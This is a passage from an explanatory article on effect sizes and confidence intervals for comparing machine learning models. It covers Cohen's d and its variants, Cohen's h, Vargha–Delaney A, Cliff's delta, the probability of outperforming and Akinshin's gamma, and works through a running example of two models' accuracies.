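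The bootstrap is much more reliable when the units are test questions, because there are usually hundreds of them. Engineers at the job site Indeed simulated a language model that answers 200 questions five times each. When they resampled the questions and kept each question's five answers together, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time, against 94.7% for a normal approximation, and the widths were almost identical. When they also resampled the answers within each question, the intervals were too wide and contained the true accuracy 98.9% of the time.

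Small test sets are still a problem when accuracy is high. If a model answers all 30 questions correctly, its accuracy is 100% in every resample, so the interval has zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that coverage is erratic and often too low with fewer than 50 questions and an accuracy of 80% or more. It recommends adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the data.

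An interval computed by resampling questions also leaves out the variation between training runs, which Knopov and Shvai attribute to retraining. A team that plans to retrain its model therefore needs an interval computed from multiple runs.

### Relative differences

A's error rate is 18.5% and B's is 19.4%. A makes 4.6% fewer errors than B (0.9/19.4) and gives 1.1% more correct answers (0.9/80.6). Both figures describe the same gap of 0.9 points, and an author who wants to impress will probably report the 4.6%. "A is 5% better" could mean a raw difference or a relative change in either errors or correct answers, so authors should write "percentage points" when they mean a raw difference.

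Now suppose B's accuracy were 98.2% and A's were 99.1%. The gap would still be 0.9 points, or nine examples in a thousand, but A would make half as many errors as B. For someone who has to find and correct every mistake, going from 18 mistakes to 9 halves the work, while going from 194 to 185 hardly changes it. Only the relative difference reflects this. But halving an error rate can also mean going from 0.2% to 0.1%, which avoids one mistake in a thousand examples and may not justify a more expensive model.

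Krishnamachari's main example shows why it is useful to report both relative and absolute differences. He simulated two ways of ordering the jobs in a computer's queue: first come, first served, and shortest remaining job first. Switching to the second cut the mean completion time by 63% (6 units of time) under a light load and by 92% (71 units) under a heavy one, so the practical benefit came almost entirely under heavy load.

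Dividing the ends of the paired interval by B's error rate gives an approximate interval for the relative reduction in errors, from 2.8% to 6.5%. This treats B's error rate as exact, which makes little difference here because B's mean error rate is 19.4% with a standard error of only 0.2 points. When the baseline error is close to zero, the ratio becomes unstable, and it is better to recompute it in every bootstrap resample if there are enough runs.

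### Confidence curves

The 95% level is a convention, and an interval at one level gives no hint of how support for different values changes within it. A confidence curve, the method that Berrar recommends, draws the intervals at every level at once. The horizontal axis has the possible true differences between the models, and the height of the curve at each one is its p-value. For the paired comparison of A and B, the curve is a tent with its peak at the estimate, 0.9, where p is 1. Horizontal slices through it give these intervals:

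| Height (p-value) | Confidence level | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 0.70 to 1.10 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.54 to 1.26 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.30 to 1.50 |

A reader can also start from a difference on the horizontal axis and read its p-value from the height of the curve. At zero, the p-value is 0.002, the result of the usual test. At half a point, the gain that might justify switching, it is about 0.04. The position of the peak shows the size of the difference, and the width of the curve shows how precisely the experiment measured it.

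The area under the curve is the average width of the intervals over all confidence levels from 0% to 100%, in the units of the metric. A smaller area means a more precise estimate. For A and B, the area is 0.26 points with the paired analysis and 0.54 with the unpaired one. Berrar suggests printing it beside the difference when a study has too many comparisons to plot. The area does not measure the size of the difference. In Berrar's experiments, the simple classifier naive Bayes beat informed guessing by 12 points on one dataset and 34 on another, with almost identical areas.

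For a given number of degrees of freedom, the area under the curve is a multiple of the standard error, which more readers already know. The curve itself is more useful, but it has to show the right comparison. To save space, Berrar draws each classifier's curve against a common baseline and judges the classifiers by how much their curves overlap. This discards the pairing, as comparing separate intervals for A and B does. Two classifiers' curves can overlap heavily even if one classifier beats the other on every split.

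### What to report first

Krishnamachari recommends reporting every headline result in the same order: the absolute difference, the relative difference if it helps, the confidence interval, the conditions under which the result holds, and finally the test. The example result would read, "A was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than B, with 4.6% fewer errors (95% interval for the difference 0.54 to 1.26 points; five shared splits; paired t-test, p = 0.002)." He recommends this order because the first three items already give readers the substance of the result, while a p-value alone gives them nothing to act on.

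Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, wants the difference and its interval to replace both leaderboard rankings and significance tests. He compared five systems that judge the sentiment of laptop reviews. MemNet was significantly better than TD-LSTM, and ATAE-LSTM was not. Yet the intervals for these two differences had almost identical lower ends, so the data gave little reason to treat the two results differently. BERT-SPC beat MemNet by nearly 5 points, with an interval from 1.3 to about 8. Bestgen's conclusion that BERT-SPC may be a substantial improvement, but that further comparisons would be welcome, is more useful than just calling the difference significant.

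His other experiment provides stronger evidence. He took a system that estimates the intensity of emotions in tweets, removed its components one at a time, and compared the versions using twenty different cross-validations of the same data. Three of the six comparisons were each significant in only three to seven of the twenty cross-validations, so the conclusion of a researcher who ran only one would have depended partly on luck. In all three, the difference in correlation (the metric for this task) never exceeded 0.018, and the lower end of the interval never exceeded 0.007. Any of the twenty intervals would have shown that the data gave no good evidence of an important difference.

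An interval can also make a result near zero informative. Indeed's engineers tested whether language models answer mathematics questions better when they reason step by step first. For Qwen 3.5 9B the difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 0.2, which shows that step-by-step reasoning made little difference to this model on these questions. Reporting only "not significant" would leave this out, because the same label would fit an interval from −20 to 20.

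Neither author offers a general rule for how large a difference has to be to matter. Bestgen leaves this to researchers and their communities, and says they should consider the resources each system needs. A team choosing between A and B would have to decide whether 0.54 points, the low end of the interval, is worth A's higher running costs. With raw units, the team can convert points of accuracy into mistakes avoided and compare their value with the cost.

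## Cohen's d and the choice of a standard deviation

Anyone who knows how much a wrong answer matters can interpret a lead of 0.9 percentage points, but a lead of 0.9 on a rating scale invented for one experiment is much harder to interpret. Standardising is meant to solve this problem by dividing the difference by a standard deviation. Both are in the same units, so the units cancel. The best-known standardised difference is Cohen's d, which Cohen introduced in 1969, but the name can refer to several different calculations.

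### Four versions for one pair of models

The usual version divides the difference between the means by the pooled standard deviation of the two models:

d = (mean of A − mean of B) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and s₁ and s₂ are the two models' standard deviations. In the example, s is 0.485, as in the unpaired t-test, so d is 0.9/0.485 = 1.86, which means A's mean is 1.86 standard deviations above B's. This version of d compares the gap between the means with how much a single model's score typically varies from run to run.

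Dividing d by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) gives 2.94, the t statistic of the unpaired test. With more runs, d settles around its true value, whereas t tends to grow.

Pooling assumes that both models have the same underlying variance. Delacre, Lakens and colleagues, in *Why Hedges’ g∗s based on the non-pooled standard deviation should be reported*, consider this unrealistic in most psychological research and prefer the square root of the plain average of the two variances. With five runs each, both methods give 1.86. If B had 20 runs but its standard deviation stayed the same, its smaller spread would carry more weight in the pooled standard deviation, and d would be 1.97.

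**Hedges' g** is d with a correction for small samples. On average d overestimates the true value, because the standard deviation in the denominator is itself an estimate. When it comes out too small, it inflates d by more than an equally large error in the other direction would shrink it. The usual approximation is

g = d × (1 − 3/(4N − 9)),

where N is the total number of runs. With ten runs the factor is 0.903, so g is 1.68. With three runs per model it is 0.80, which means that an uncorrected d is about 25% too large on average. The correction removes the average error, but any one estimate may still be far off.

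For paired data, there is some dispute about how strong the correction should be. *A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals, Part I* (Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau, 2018) bases it on 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom, which is eight here and gives the 1.68 above. The alternative is n − 1, or four, which gives 1.48. Fitts discusses this choice in *Commentary on “A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals”*. A's and B's standard deviations come from the same five splits, so together they provide less information than two independent estimates would. With a correlation of 0.83, they have about 4.7 degrees of freedom between them, which would put g at roughly 1.5.

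**Glass's delta** divides by the standard deviation of the baseline alone. With B as the baseline, it is 0.9/0.442 = 2.04. It compares A's lead with the variation that users of B already see, and it is a sensible choice when the new method might change the spread as well as the mean. It is also useful for comparing several new models with one baseline, because every lead is divided by the same number. But as Delacre and colleagues point out, it is not always obvious which group is the control, and the choice affects the result. If A were the baseline here, delta would be 1.72.

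**The paired version, d_z,** divides the mean of the paired differences by their standard deviation. That gives 0.9/0.292 = 3.09, which is also the paired t statistic divided by √5. d_z measures how consistent A's lead is from one split to the next.

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, shows how much the choice of standard deviation matters with ten pairs of invented film ratings, which average 8.7 for one film and 7.7 for the other. d is 1.13 if different people rated the two films, and d_z is 1.50 if the same ten people rated both. A researcher would need 44 people in the unpaired design, but 8 in the paired one, to have a 95% chance of a significant result in a repeat. d_z is therefore the right figure for planning a paired experiment.

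As a description of size, d_z has the serious drawback, noted by Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau, that it combines the difference between the means with the correlation between the measurements. A large value can therefore come from a large difference, or from a small difference and a strong correlation. They recommend using the pooled standard deviation for both paired and unpaired designs. Lakens also generally recommends versions of Cohen's d that can be compared across designs, though he thinks d_z is defensible for some questions.

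One such version multiplies d_z by √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation. In the example this gives 3.09 × 0.58 = 1.79, close to the pooled 1.86. A table in the 2018 review mistakenly divides by the square root instead, which would give 5.3. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau (2019) corrected the error in *Corrigendum to “A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals”*.

Still, d_z has one advantage for comparing models: it is unaffected by differences in difficulty between splits that change both models' scores equally. If all five splits had been equally hard, with the same models and the same lead, the pooled standard deviation would have been about 0.21 and d about 4.4, but d_z would still have been 3.09.

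Published values of d_z can look very large next to ordinary values of d. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, had language models write short descriptions of invented patients. Clinical experts rated the descriptions higher when the model had received a detailed psychological account of the patient, with a d_z of up to 1.98. The advantage was large relative to how much it varied, but d_z does not show how many points it amounted to on the rating scale. A simple remedy is to report two versions. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, a study of associations between words and colours, reports d_z alongside a version based on the average standard deviation of the two conditions, because the two measures have different denominators.

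### Runs, questions or datasets

The versions above range from 1.68 to 3.09, but all use variation between training runs. Changing the unit of analysis alters the result far more.

Suppose the researcher takes one trained copy of each model, with accuracies of 81.5% for A and 80.6% for B, and treats each test question as an observation, scored 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The standard deviation of these scores is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. It is 0.388 for A and 0.395 for B, or 0.392 when pooled. The gap in accuracy is 0.009, so d is 0.009/0.392 = 0.023. This is about 80 times smaller than 1.86, although the gap is the same.

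A third option is to score both models on many datasets and use the standard deviation of scores across datasets. If the average gap were again 0.9 points and this standard deviation were 10 points, d would be 0.09.

| What varies | Standard deviation (points) | d for a gap of 0.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 0.485 | 1.86 |
| Test questions | 39.2 | 0.023 |
| Datasets (invented spread) | 10 | 0.09 |

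All three values are valid. The value for runs shows whether the gap is large relative to the random variation between training runs. The value for questions compares the gap with the spread between right and wrong answers, so it is nearly always small. Even a ten-point lead, 85% against 75%, gives a d of only 0.25. Accuracy alone determines the standard deviation of right-or-wrong scores, so this d doesn't measure how stable either model is. The value for datasets compares the gap with the spread between easy and hard tests.

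Software can make this choice for the researcher. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a tool that scores language models example by example and reports a pooled d beside its significance tests. A d computed from those scores uses the standard deviation across examples. That standard deviation ignores the pairing of the scores, even when the p-value comes from a paired test.

*COMPASS* (Flynn, 2026) reports values of Cohen's d without stating beside them what the standard deviation measures, so readers have to infer the unit. The COMPASS method adapts a language model to one language at a time, using selected training data from other languages. Flynn compared it with training on the target language alone, using Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 42 languages. The average score rose by 7.7, 4.4 and 5.0 points for three base models, and the reported values of d for these gains range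 from 0.72 to 0.85.

The scores fit variation between languages best. Gains of 4.4 to 7.7 points produce those values of d only if the standard deviations are between about 5 and 11 points. The standard deviation between questions would be close to 50 points, since the models get about half of the questions right, and d would then be no more than about 0.15. Variation between training runs is also an unlikely explanation, because retraining would rarely move an average over 42 languages by five points or more.

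The denominator could still be the standard deviation of either the scores across languages or the gains. If it were that of the gains, and the gains were roughly normal, a d of 0.8 would mean that about one language in five got worse. But Flynn reports that, for one of the three base models, COMPASS beat training on the target language alone in every language. The denominator is therefore more likely to be the standard deviation of the scores, so that d compares the improvement with how much the model's performance varies between languages. This is a reasonable comparison, but it does not show how far the gain exceeded training noise.

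Readers cannot interpret a d without knowing its unit of analysis. With the standard deviations in the table, a d of 0.8 could mean a gap of 0.4 points if the unit is the run, 8 points if it is the dataset, or 31 points if it is the question.

### Cohen's h for proportions

When the data are proportions, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly, researchers can use Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

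The angles are in radians, so h lies between −π and π. For accuracies of 0.815 and 0.806, h is 0.023, the same as the d for questions. h and d agree closely when the proportions are close together and neither is near 0 or 1.

Cohen's h uses the arcsine because a given gap is easier to detect near the ends of the scale, where right-or-wrong scores vary less. The arcsine stretches the scale at both ends, so equal values of h are about equally detectable with the same number of questions. For accuracies of 99.1% and 98.2%, also 0.9 points apart, h is 0.079, more than three times the earlier 0.023. The standard error of h for two separate sets of questions is roughly √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), whatever the accuracies. With 1,000 questions per model it is 0.045, about twice the h of 0.023. This formula doesn't apply if both models answer the same questions, because h takes no account of pairing.

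Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, use h to measure how much a model's accuracy changes when someone rewords a question or adds typing errors. The usual measure, the relative drop in accuracy, gives very different magnitudes for a fall and the reverse rise. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a drop of −700%. The corresponding values of h are −1.57 and 1.57. The relative drop is also undefined when the model gets the original question wrong and some of the rewordings right, while h is always defined.

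Ackerman and colleagues calculate that a fall in accuracy from 1.0 to 0.8 is more than twice as large in h as a fall from 0.8 to 0.6. Starting from 0.8, accuracy would have to drop to about 0.36 to match it. This stretching makes sense for comparing how detectable two changes are, but less sense if every wrong answer matters equally, since the first two falls each add 20 wrong answers per hundred.

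Some studies need both d and h. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could alter their own internal activity to raise a score while repeating a fixed sentence. They used d for a continuous reading of that activity and h for the share of cases in which the model described the sentence as, for example, positive. Of 120 comparisons, 45 were significant in the expected direction, but every d and h was below 0.5. They concluded that any control was weak relative to the overall variation. The unit of analysis was the sentence, and each dataset had about 250, enough to make quite modest effects significant.

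### An interval for d

A value of d from ten runs is very imprecise. A common approximation for its standard error is

SE = √[(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂))]

The first term reflects uncertainty about the difference between the means, and the second reflects uncertainty about the standard deviation. In the example they are 0.40 and 0.17, so the standard error is 0.76. The 95% interval is 1.86 ± 1.96 × 0.76, or about 0.4 to 3.3.

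This approximation is meant for large samples. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau compared it with the true variance for groups of 3 to 20 observations and found it about 19% too low on average. The approximate interval is also symmetric, while the distribution of d has a longer tail toward large values.

The exact method uses the non-central t distribution, which describes how t varies when there is a real difference. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom and on a non-centrality parameter, which for two groups is the true d divided by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). The calculation works as follows:

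1. Compute t from the data. Here it is 2.94, with eight degrees of freedom.
2. Find the non-centrality parameter for which a t of 2.94 or more would have a probability of only 2.5%. This is about 0.46.
3. Find the one for which a t of 2.94 or less would have a probability of only 2.5%. This is about 5.29.
4. Multiply both by √(1/5 + 1/5) to turn them back into values of d.

The result is 0.29 to 3.35. A computer has to search for the two parameters because no simple formula gives them. The method is exact if the scores are normal and the two models have equal variances. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau (2020), in *Erratum to Appendix C of “A review of effect sizes”*, acknowledge that the 2018 review was too critical of the method because a figure displayed the method's results incorrectly.

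Both intervals treat the runs as unpaired. An approximation that allows for the pairing gives an interval of about 0.6 to 3.1, which is not much narrower, although pairing halved the width of the interval for the raw difference. Pairing makes the estimate of the difference between the means more precise, but not the estimate of the standard deviation in the denominator. The 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 0.33 to 0.93 points. Even if the researcher knew that the true gap was exactly 0.9 points, d could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7.

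The interval for d_z is wider still, from 0.85 to 5.3, calculated with the same exact method from the paired t of 6.90 with four degrees of freedom.

This uncertainty matters when d is used to plan another experiment. If the true d is 1.86, six runs per model give an unpaired test at least an 80% chance of a significant result. If it is 0.4, which is also within the interval, the same chance requires about 100 runs per model. The interval for the unpaired d in Lakens's film ratings is also wide, from 0.16 to 2.06, and he concludes that "we hardly have any idea of how large the difference is".

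### Is it worth standardising?

Lakens gives three reasons for standardising. It expresses effects on a common scale whatever the original measure, lets a meta-analysis combine studies that used different measures, and helps with planning sample sizes.

The first reason has some merit in machine learning, where one paper may report accuracy, a translation score and a judge's ratings. Suppose that a judge also scored A and B from 1 to 10, and A led by 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 0.25 between runs. Nobody can directly compare 0.3 rating points with 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. Dividing each lead by its standard deviation gives 1.2 for the ratings and 1.86 for accuracy, so A's lead in accuracy is larger relative to the variation between runs. For a rating scale with no natural meaning, d may be the easiest figure to interpret.

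The main objection is that d can change even when the models' mean scores stay the same. If each of the five scores were the average of four independent runs, the standard deviation would halve and d would double to 3.71, but A would still be 0.9 points better than B. A researcher could therefore make an improvement look twice as large by changing what counts as a run.

The same problem affects meta-analysis, where standardising is supposed to be most useful. Suppose two laboratories both find that A leads by 0.9 points, but the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 points in the first and 0.6 in the second. The first reports a d of 3.0 and the second a d of 1.5. A meta-analyst who had only these figures would try to explain why A's lead was twice as large in the first laboratory, although it was the same in both. It is better to combine the raw differences when the studies used the same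 metric on the same test. If the metrics differ, standardising may be unavoidable, but the studies should at least share a unit of analysis, because averaging a d based on variation between runs with one based on variation between questions would produce a meaningless number.

Reporting the raw difference and the standard deviation together is more informative than reporting d alone, because readers can calculate d from those two figures but cannot recover either figure from d. The two figures also show the size of the difference relative to run-to-run noise just as well as d does. A team that trains a model once and uses that copy has good reason to care about this noise, since a lead of 0.9 points could come with a run-to-run variation of half a point or of five points.

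Cohen's d also does not show whether the lead is worth A's higher running costs. Delacre and colleagues stress that an effect size does not by itself measure importance, and that judging practical significance typically means comparing costs with benefits.

For accuracy and other metrics with meaningful units, d is an optional addition to the raw difference. It is more useful for arbitrary scales and for combining results across metrics. A paper that reports d should include the version, the unit and the interval, for example "d = 1.86, using the pooled standard deviation of five training runs per model (95% interval 0.29 to 3.35, treating the runs as unpaired)".

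## Effect sizes that use only the order of scores, and robust alternatives to d

The value of Cohen's d depends on which standard deviation the author chooses, and one failed run can change it greatly. Order-based effect sizes don't use a standard deviation, because they measure only how often one model scores higher than the other.

### Counting wins

The Vargha–Delaney A is the probability that a random run of one model beats a random run of the other, with a tie counting as half a win. Many authors write it VDA, which here avoids confusion with model A. To estimate it, the researcher compares every run of A with every run of B:

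| A's run | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 81.9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 80.8 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 82.1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 81.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 1 | 2 |

VDA is (22 + 0.5)/25 = 0.90. It would be 0.5 if neither model tended to score higher, 1 if A won every comparison and 0 if B did.

Cliff's delta is the share of wins minus the share of losses, which is 22/25 − 2/25 = 0.80. It runs from −1 to 1. If W, T and L are the shares of wins, ties and losses, then VDA is W + T/2, and the three shares add up to 1. Therefore

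2 × VDA − 1 = 2W + T − (W + T + L) = W − L = delta.

The two measures contain the same information, so a paper needs to report only one of them. Delta is also the same as the rank-biserial correlation (Fiel Peres, 2026, *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*), so readers may see it under that name.

The Mann–Whitney test, an unpaired test based only on the order of the scores, uses the same count. Its statistic U is the number of wins plus half the ties, here 22.5, and VDA is U divided by the number of comparisons. If the two models had the same distribution of scores, U would be 12.5 on average. There are 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two groups of five, and 10 of them give a U at least as far from 12.5 as 22.5 is, so p is 10/252, or about 0.04.

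VDA measures effect size, not statistical significance, although *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019) uses the term "statistical significance" to describe how large a VDA is. If each model had three runs and A won all nine comparisons, VDA would be 1, but the exact p-value would still be 0.10.

If both models' scores are normal with the same spread, VDA follows directly from d. The difference between a random run of A and a random run of B then has a mean of d standard deviations and a spread of √2 standard deviations. The probability that it is positive is

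VDA = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For d = 1.86 this gives 0.91, very close to the 0.90 from counting.

Order-based measures are most useful when the distances between scores mean little. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) uses 64,380 records of software-writing agents' work to examine how the agents' behaviour relates to their success. Its behavioural metrics include ratios between fixed limits, counts with a few huge values, and lengths that span three orders of magnitude. A standard deviation would summarise many of these metrics poorly. Taking logarithms or changing the units keeps the values in the same order, so VDA and delta don't change.

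### Same split or any split

The 25 comparisons ignore the pairing of scores by split. A beat B on all five splits, so the paired probability of outperforming is 1.00. The unpaired value of 0.90 applies to someone who trains A and B on different splits, and the paired value to someone who trains both on the same split.

The two measures can favour different models. In the earlier example, A scored 80, 81 and 82 on three splits, and B scored 80.1, 81.1 and 80. A wins one of the three splits, but it wins five of the nine cross-comparisons and ties one, which gives a VDA of 0.61. A paper that reports a "probability of improvement" therefore has to state which comparisons it counted.

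Five wins out of five is also weak evidence about the true probability of winning. An exact 95% interval for that probability runs from 0.48 to 1, which just includes 0.5, where each model is equally likely to win.

### A rule for benchmarks

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, propose using the paired probability of outperforming to judge whether one learning algorithm is better than another. They first measured what makes scores vary in five tasks: image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule.

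They varied the choice of data, the random alteration of training examples, the starting weights, dropout (randomly switching off network parts during training) and the order of the examples. For each source, they trained with 200 different seeds while holding the others fixed. They also repeated the search for hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, 20 times with each of three search methods. The choice of data caused the most variance. The starting weights, which researchers vary most often, generally caused less than half as much, and the hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting weights.

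Ideally, every run would have its own hyperparameter search, but 100 such runs took 1,070 hours. Searching once and varying everything else took 21 hours. This faster method is biased because the chosen settings may happen to suit one split, but it was much better than varying only the starting weights. Even 100 runs that varied only the starting weights were never more precise than about two ideal runs.

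Their decision rule has four steps:

1. Train both algorithms on the same k random splits, varying as many other sources as possible.
2. Compute the share of splits on which A scores higher.
3. Bootstrap the pairs to get a 95% interval for that share.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above a threshold, for which they recommend 0.75.

Bouthillier and colleagues call the first condition statistical significance and the second meaningfulness. They say the research community should set the threshold, and they suggest 0.75 because it separated random fluctuations from published improvements well in their five tasks. This threshold therefore reflects the size of published gains and doesn't measure how much a gain matters in practice. In the example, if the differences are normally distributed, a paired probability of 0.75 corresponds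 to an average lead of 0.2 points. With unpaired runs, the same probability would require a lead of 0.46 points.

The second condition is also weaker than it looks, because it requires only the upper end of the interval to exceed 0.75. With 20 wins in 29 runs, the minimum number they recommend, the interval is about 0.52 to 0.86, so the rule declares A better even though the observed share of wins is 0.69. An interval can't fit entirely between 0.5 and 0.75 until there are about 60 runs. Below that number, any result that meets the first condition also meets the second, so the rule is just a significance test.

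The figure of 29 is too low for this rule. It comes from a formula for the Mann–Whitney test, which uses all the cross-comparisons, and is meant to give a 5% risk of missing a true probability of 0.75. With 29 paired wins and losses, the risk is about 17%.

With fewer runs the bootstrap can fail altogether. If A wins all five splits, the interval has zero width, as it does for a model that answers every test question correctly, and A counts as better under the rule. If the two algorithms were equally good, A would still win all five splits in one experiment in 32, and with only three splits it would win them all in one experiment in eight. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this bootstrap only when the probability that A beats B is below 0.95.

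To measure error rates, they simulated pairs of algorithms using the variances from their five tasks:

| Method | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

A false negative here means missing an advantage when the true probability of outperforming is at least 0.75. The simulation put comparing averages at a disadvantage by requiring an average lead of about two standard deviations, a threshold chosen to match typical published improvements. For normal scores, such a lead corresponds to a probability of 0.92, so comparing averages was bound to miss most advantages between 0.75 and 0.92. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is the main problem and that a t-test would adjust it to the variance and the number of runs.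 The simulation is good evidence against a fixed threshold for averages, but it doesn't show that counting wins is better than an interval for the mean difference.

### Later use

The measure has since become common in reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error. Researchers there usually call it the probability of improvement and cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* for it. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) uses it to compare a new method with PPO, a standard algorithm, on 61 Atari games with at least five seeds per game. The measure suits this comparison because the aim was to find out whether the new method generally did at least as well as PPO, regardless of the size of the gain.

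Definitions vary, particularly in how they treat ties. The formula that Bouthillier and colleagues give counts a tie as no win, VDA counts it as half a win, and the main formula in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* counts it as a full win. If two models always tied, the three formulas would give 0, 0.5 and 1. For paired data, Fiel Peres relays a recommendation to report the result twice, once leaving ties out and once counting each as half a win.

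*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) extends the idea to several methods with a "probability of dominance", the probability that one method beats all the others. This probability tends to fall as more methods are compared, and several good methods may have similar values. Other researchers still prefer tests of the mean. For example, *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), which also studies variation in benchmark scores, compares algorithms with a paired t-test over 50 seeds.

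### The ceiling

The main weakness of all these measures is that they cannot exceed 1. The paired probability is 1 whether A beats B by 0.01 points on every split or by 20. The unpaired version has the same limit. If each of A's scores were half a point higher, A would win all 25 comparisons, and any further gain would leave VDA unchanged.

Effect sizes that use only the order of scores also don't reflect the size of a loss. A model that wins nine comparisons in ten by 0.1 points and loses the tenth by 30 has a probability of outperforming of 0.9, although its average score is 2.9 points lower than the other model's.

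Adding a significance test does not solve this. *Impacts of Bad ESP (Early Size Predictions) on Software Effort Estimation* (2016) treats two sets of results as different only if a bootstrap test is significant and VDA is at least 0.6. The VDA threshold excludes differences that are significant only because the sample is large, but a tiny, perfectly consistent gain would pass both checks.

HERA, a program for ranking methods that were tested on the same cases, adds a check on size. Von Erdmannsdorff (2026), in *HERA*, requires three things before one method can win against another:

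- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test based on ranks, is significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.
- Cliff's delta exceeds a threshold.
- The relative difference between the means exceeds a second threshold.

The relative difference is the gap between the two means divided by their average. For A and B it is 0.9/81.05, or 1.1%. HERA treats a comparison as neutral if either the delta or the relative difference is too small, so a consistent gain of 0.01 points can count as neutral even if its delta is 1.

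How well this works depends on the second threshold. HERA derives both thresholds from the data by bootstrapping and sets a lower limit for the second based on the standard error of the mean. That limit falls as the number of cases grows, so a trivial gain could still pass if measured precisely enough. The result also depends on the metric, because a minimum relative difference of 2% would reject A's lead in accuracy but accept the same lead in error rate, where the relative difference is 4.7%. A team that needs a gain of at least half a point to justify switching to A would do better to set that as the minimum.

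HERA would not help with the example, because five pairs are too few for either an exact Wilcoxon test or the sign-flip test to reach significance. HERA's *Methodological Guidelines & Limitations* set a minimum of 16 cases, suggest 25 to 30 for stable intervals, and describe the ranking method as a heuristic.

### Akinshin's gamma

Akinshin's gamma keeps the distances between scores but limits the influence of outliers. It has the same form as d, with medians in place of means and the median absolute deviation (MAD) in place of the standard deviation. For A and B, the calculation is:

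1. The difference of the medians is 1.1.
2. A's scores differ from their median by 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 in order of size. The middle value, 0.4, is A's MAD. B's is 0.3.
3. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation for normal data, and gives 0.59 and 0.44.
4. The pooled value is the square root of the average of their squares, 0.52.
5. Gamma is 1.1/0.52 = 2.10.

Unlike VDA, gamma has no ceiling. It is undefined, however, if more than half of each model's scores are identical. Here is how the measures respond to two changes in A's scores:

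| A's scores | d | VDA | Splits won | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 1.86 | 0.90 | 5 of 5 | 2.10 |
| 20 points higher on every run | 43 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | 40 |
| 50.8 instead of 80.8 on run 3 | −0.52 | 0.78 | 4 of 5 | 2.10 |

The failed run reverses the sign of d but does not affect gamma. VDA falls, but it would fall by the same amount if the run had scored 80.0. Gamma, like the median difference, describes the runs that worked, so a paper that reports either should also give the number of failed runs.

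### How Autorank chooses

Autorank (Herbold, 2020) is a Python package that compares methods across many datasets and chooses the statistics automatically, for users who are not experts in statistics. It applies the Shapiro–Wilk test of normality to each method's scores, with a stricter cut-off when there are more methods. If every method passes, Autorank reports means, standard deviations and Cohen's d. If any method fails, it reports medians, MADs and gamma for all methods.

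In the example, both models' scores pass the normality test, so Autorank would report d = 1.86. If A's third run had failed, A's scores would no longer pass, and Autorank would switch to gamma and report 2.10, a larger advantage for A even though one of its runs had failed.

Autorank's choice between d and gamma also depends on the other methods in the table, so adding a third method with skewed scores can change the effect size for the first two from d to gamma. With few datasets, the normality test is unlikely to detect skewed scores, so Autorank will usually choose d when a single outlier distorts it most. Researchers are safer choosing the measure in advance and reporting the raw difference with it.

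The documentation for *Autorank* version 1.3.0 unintentionally shows how much the choice of effect size matters. In its comparison of six sets of simulated scores, two parts of the sample output give different values under the name gamma. For the three weakest sets, one part gives 0.64, 0.85 and 0.92, and the other gives 1.61, 3.03 and 4.76. Only the second group matches the printed medians and MADs. The first is almost certainly Cliff's delta, since each value is a multiple of 1/2,500 and two sets of 50 scores give 2,500 comparisons. The two weakest sets have similar deltas because both values are close to the maximum of 1, but their gammas are far apart.

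## Where "small", "medium" and "large" come from

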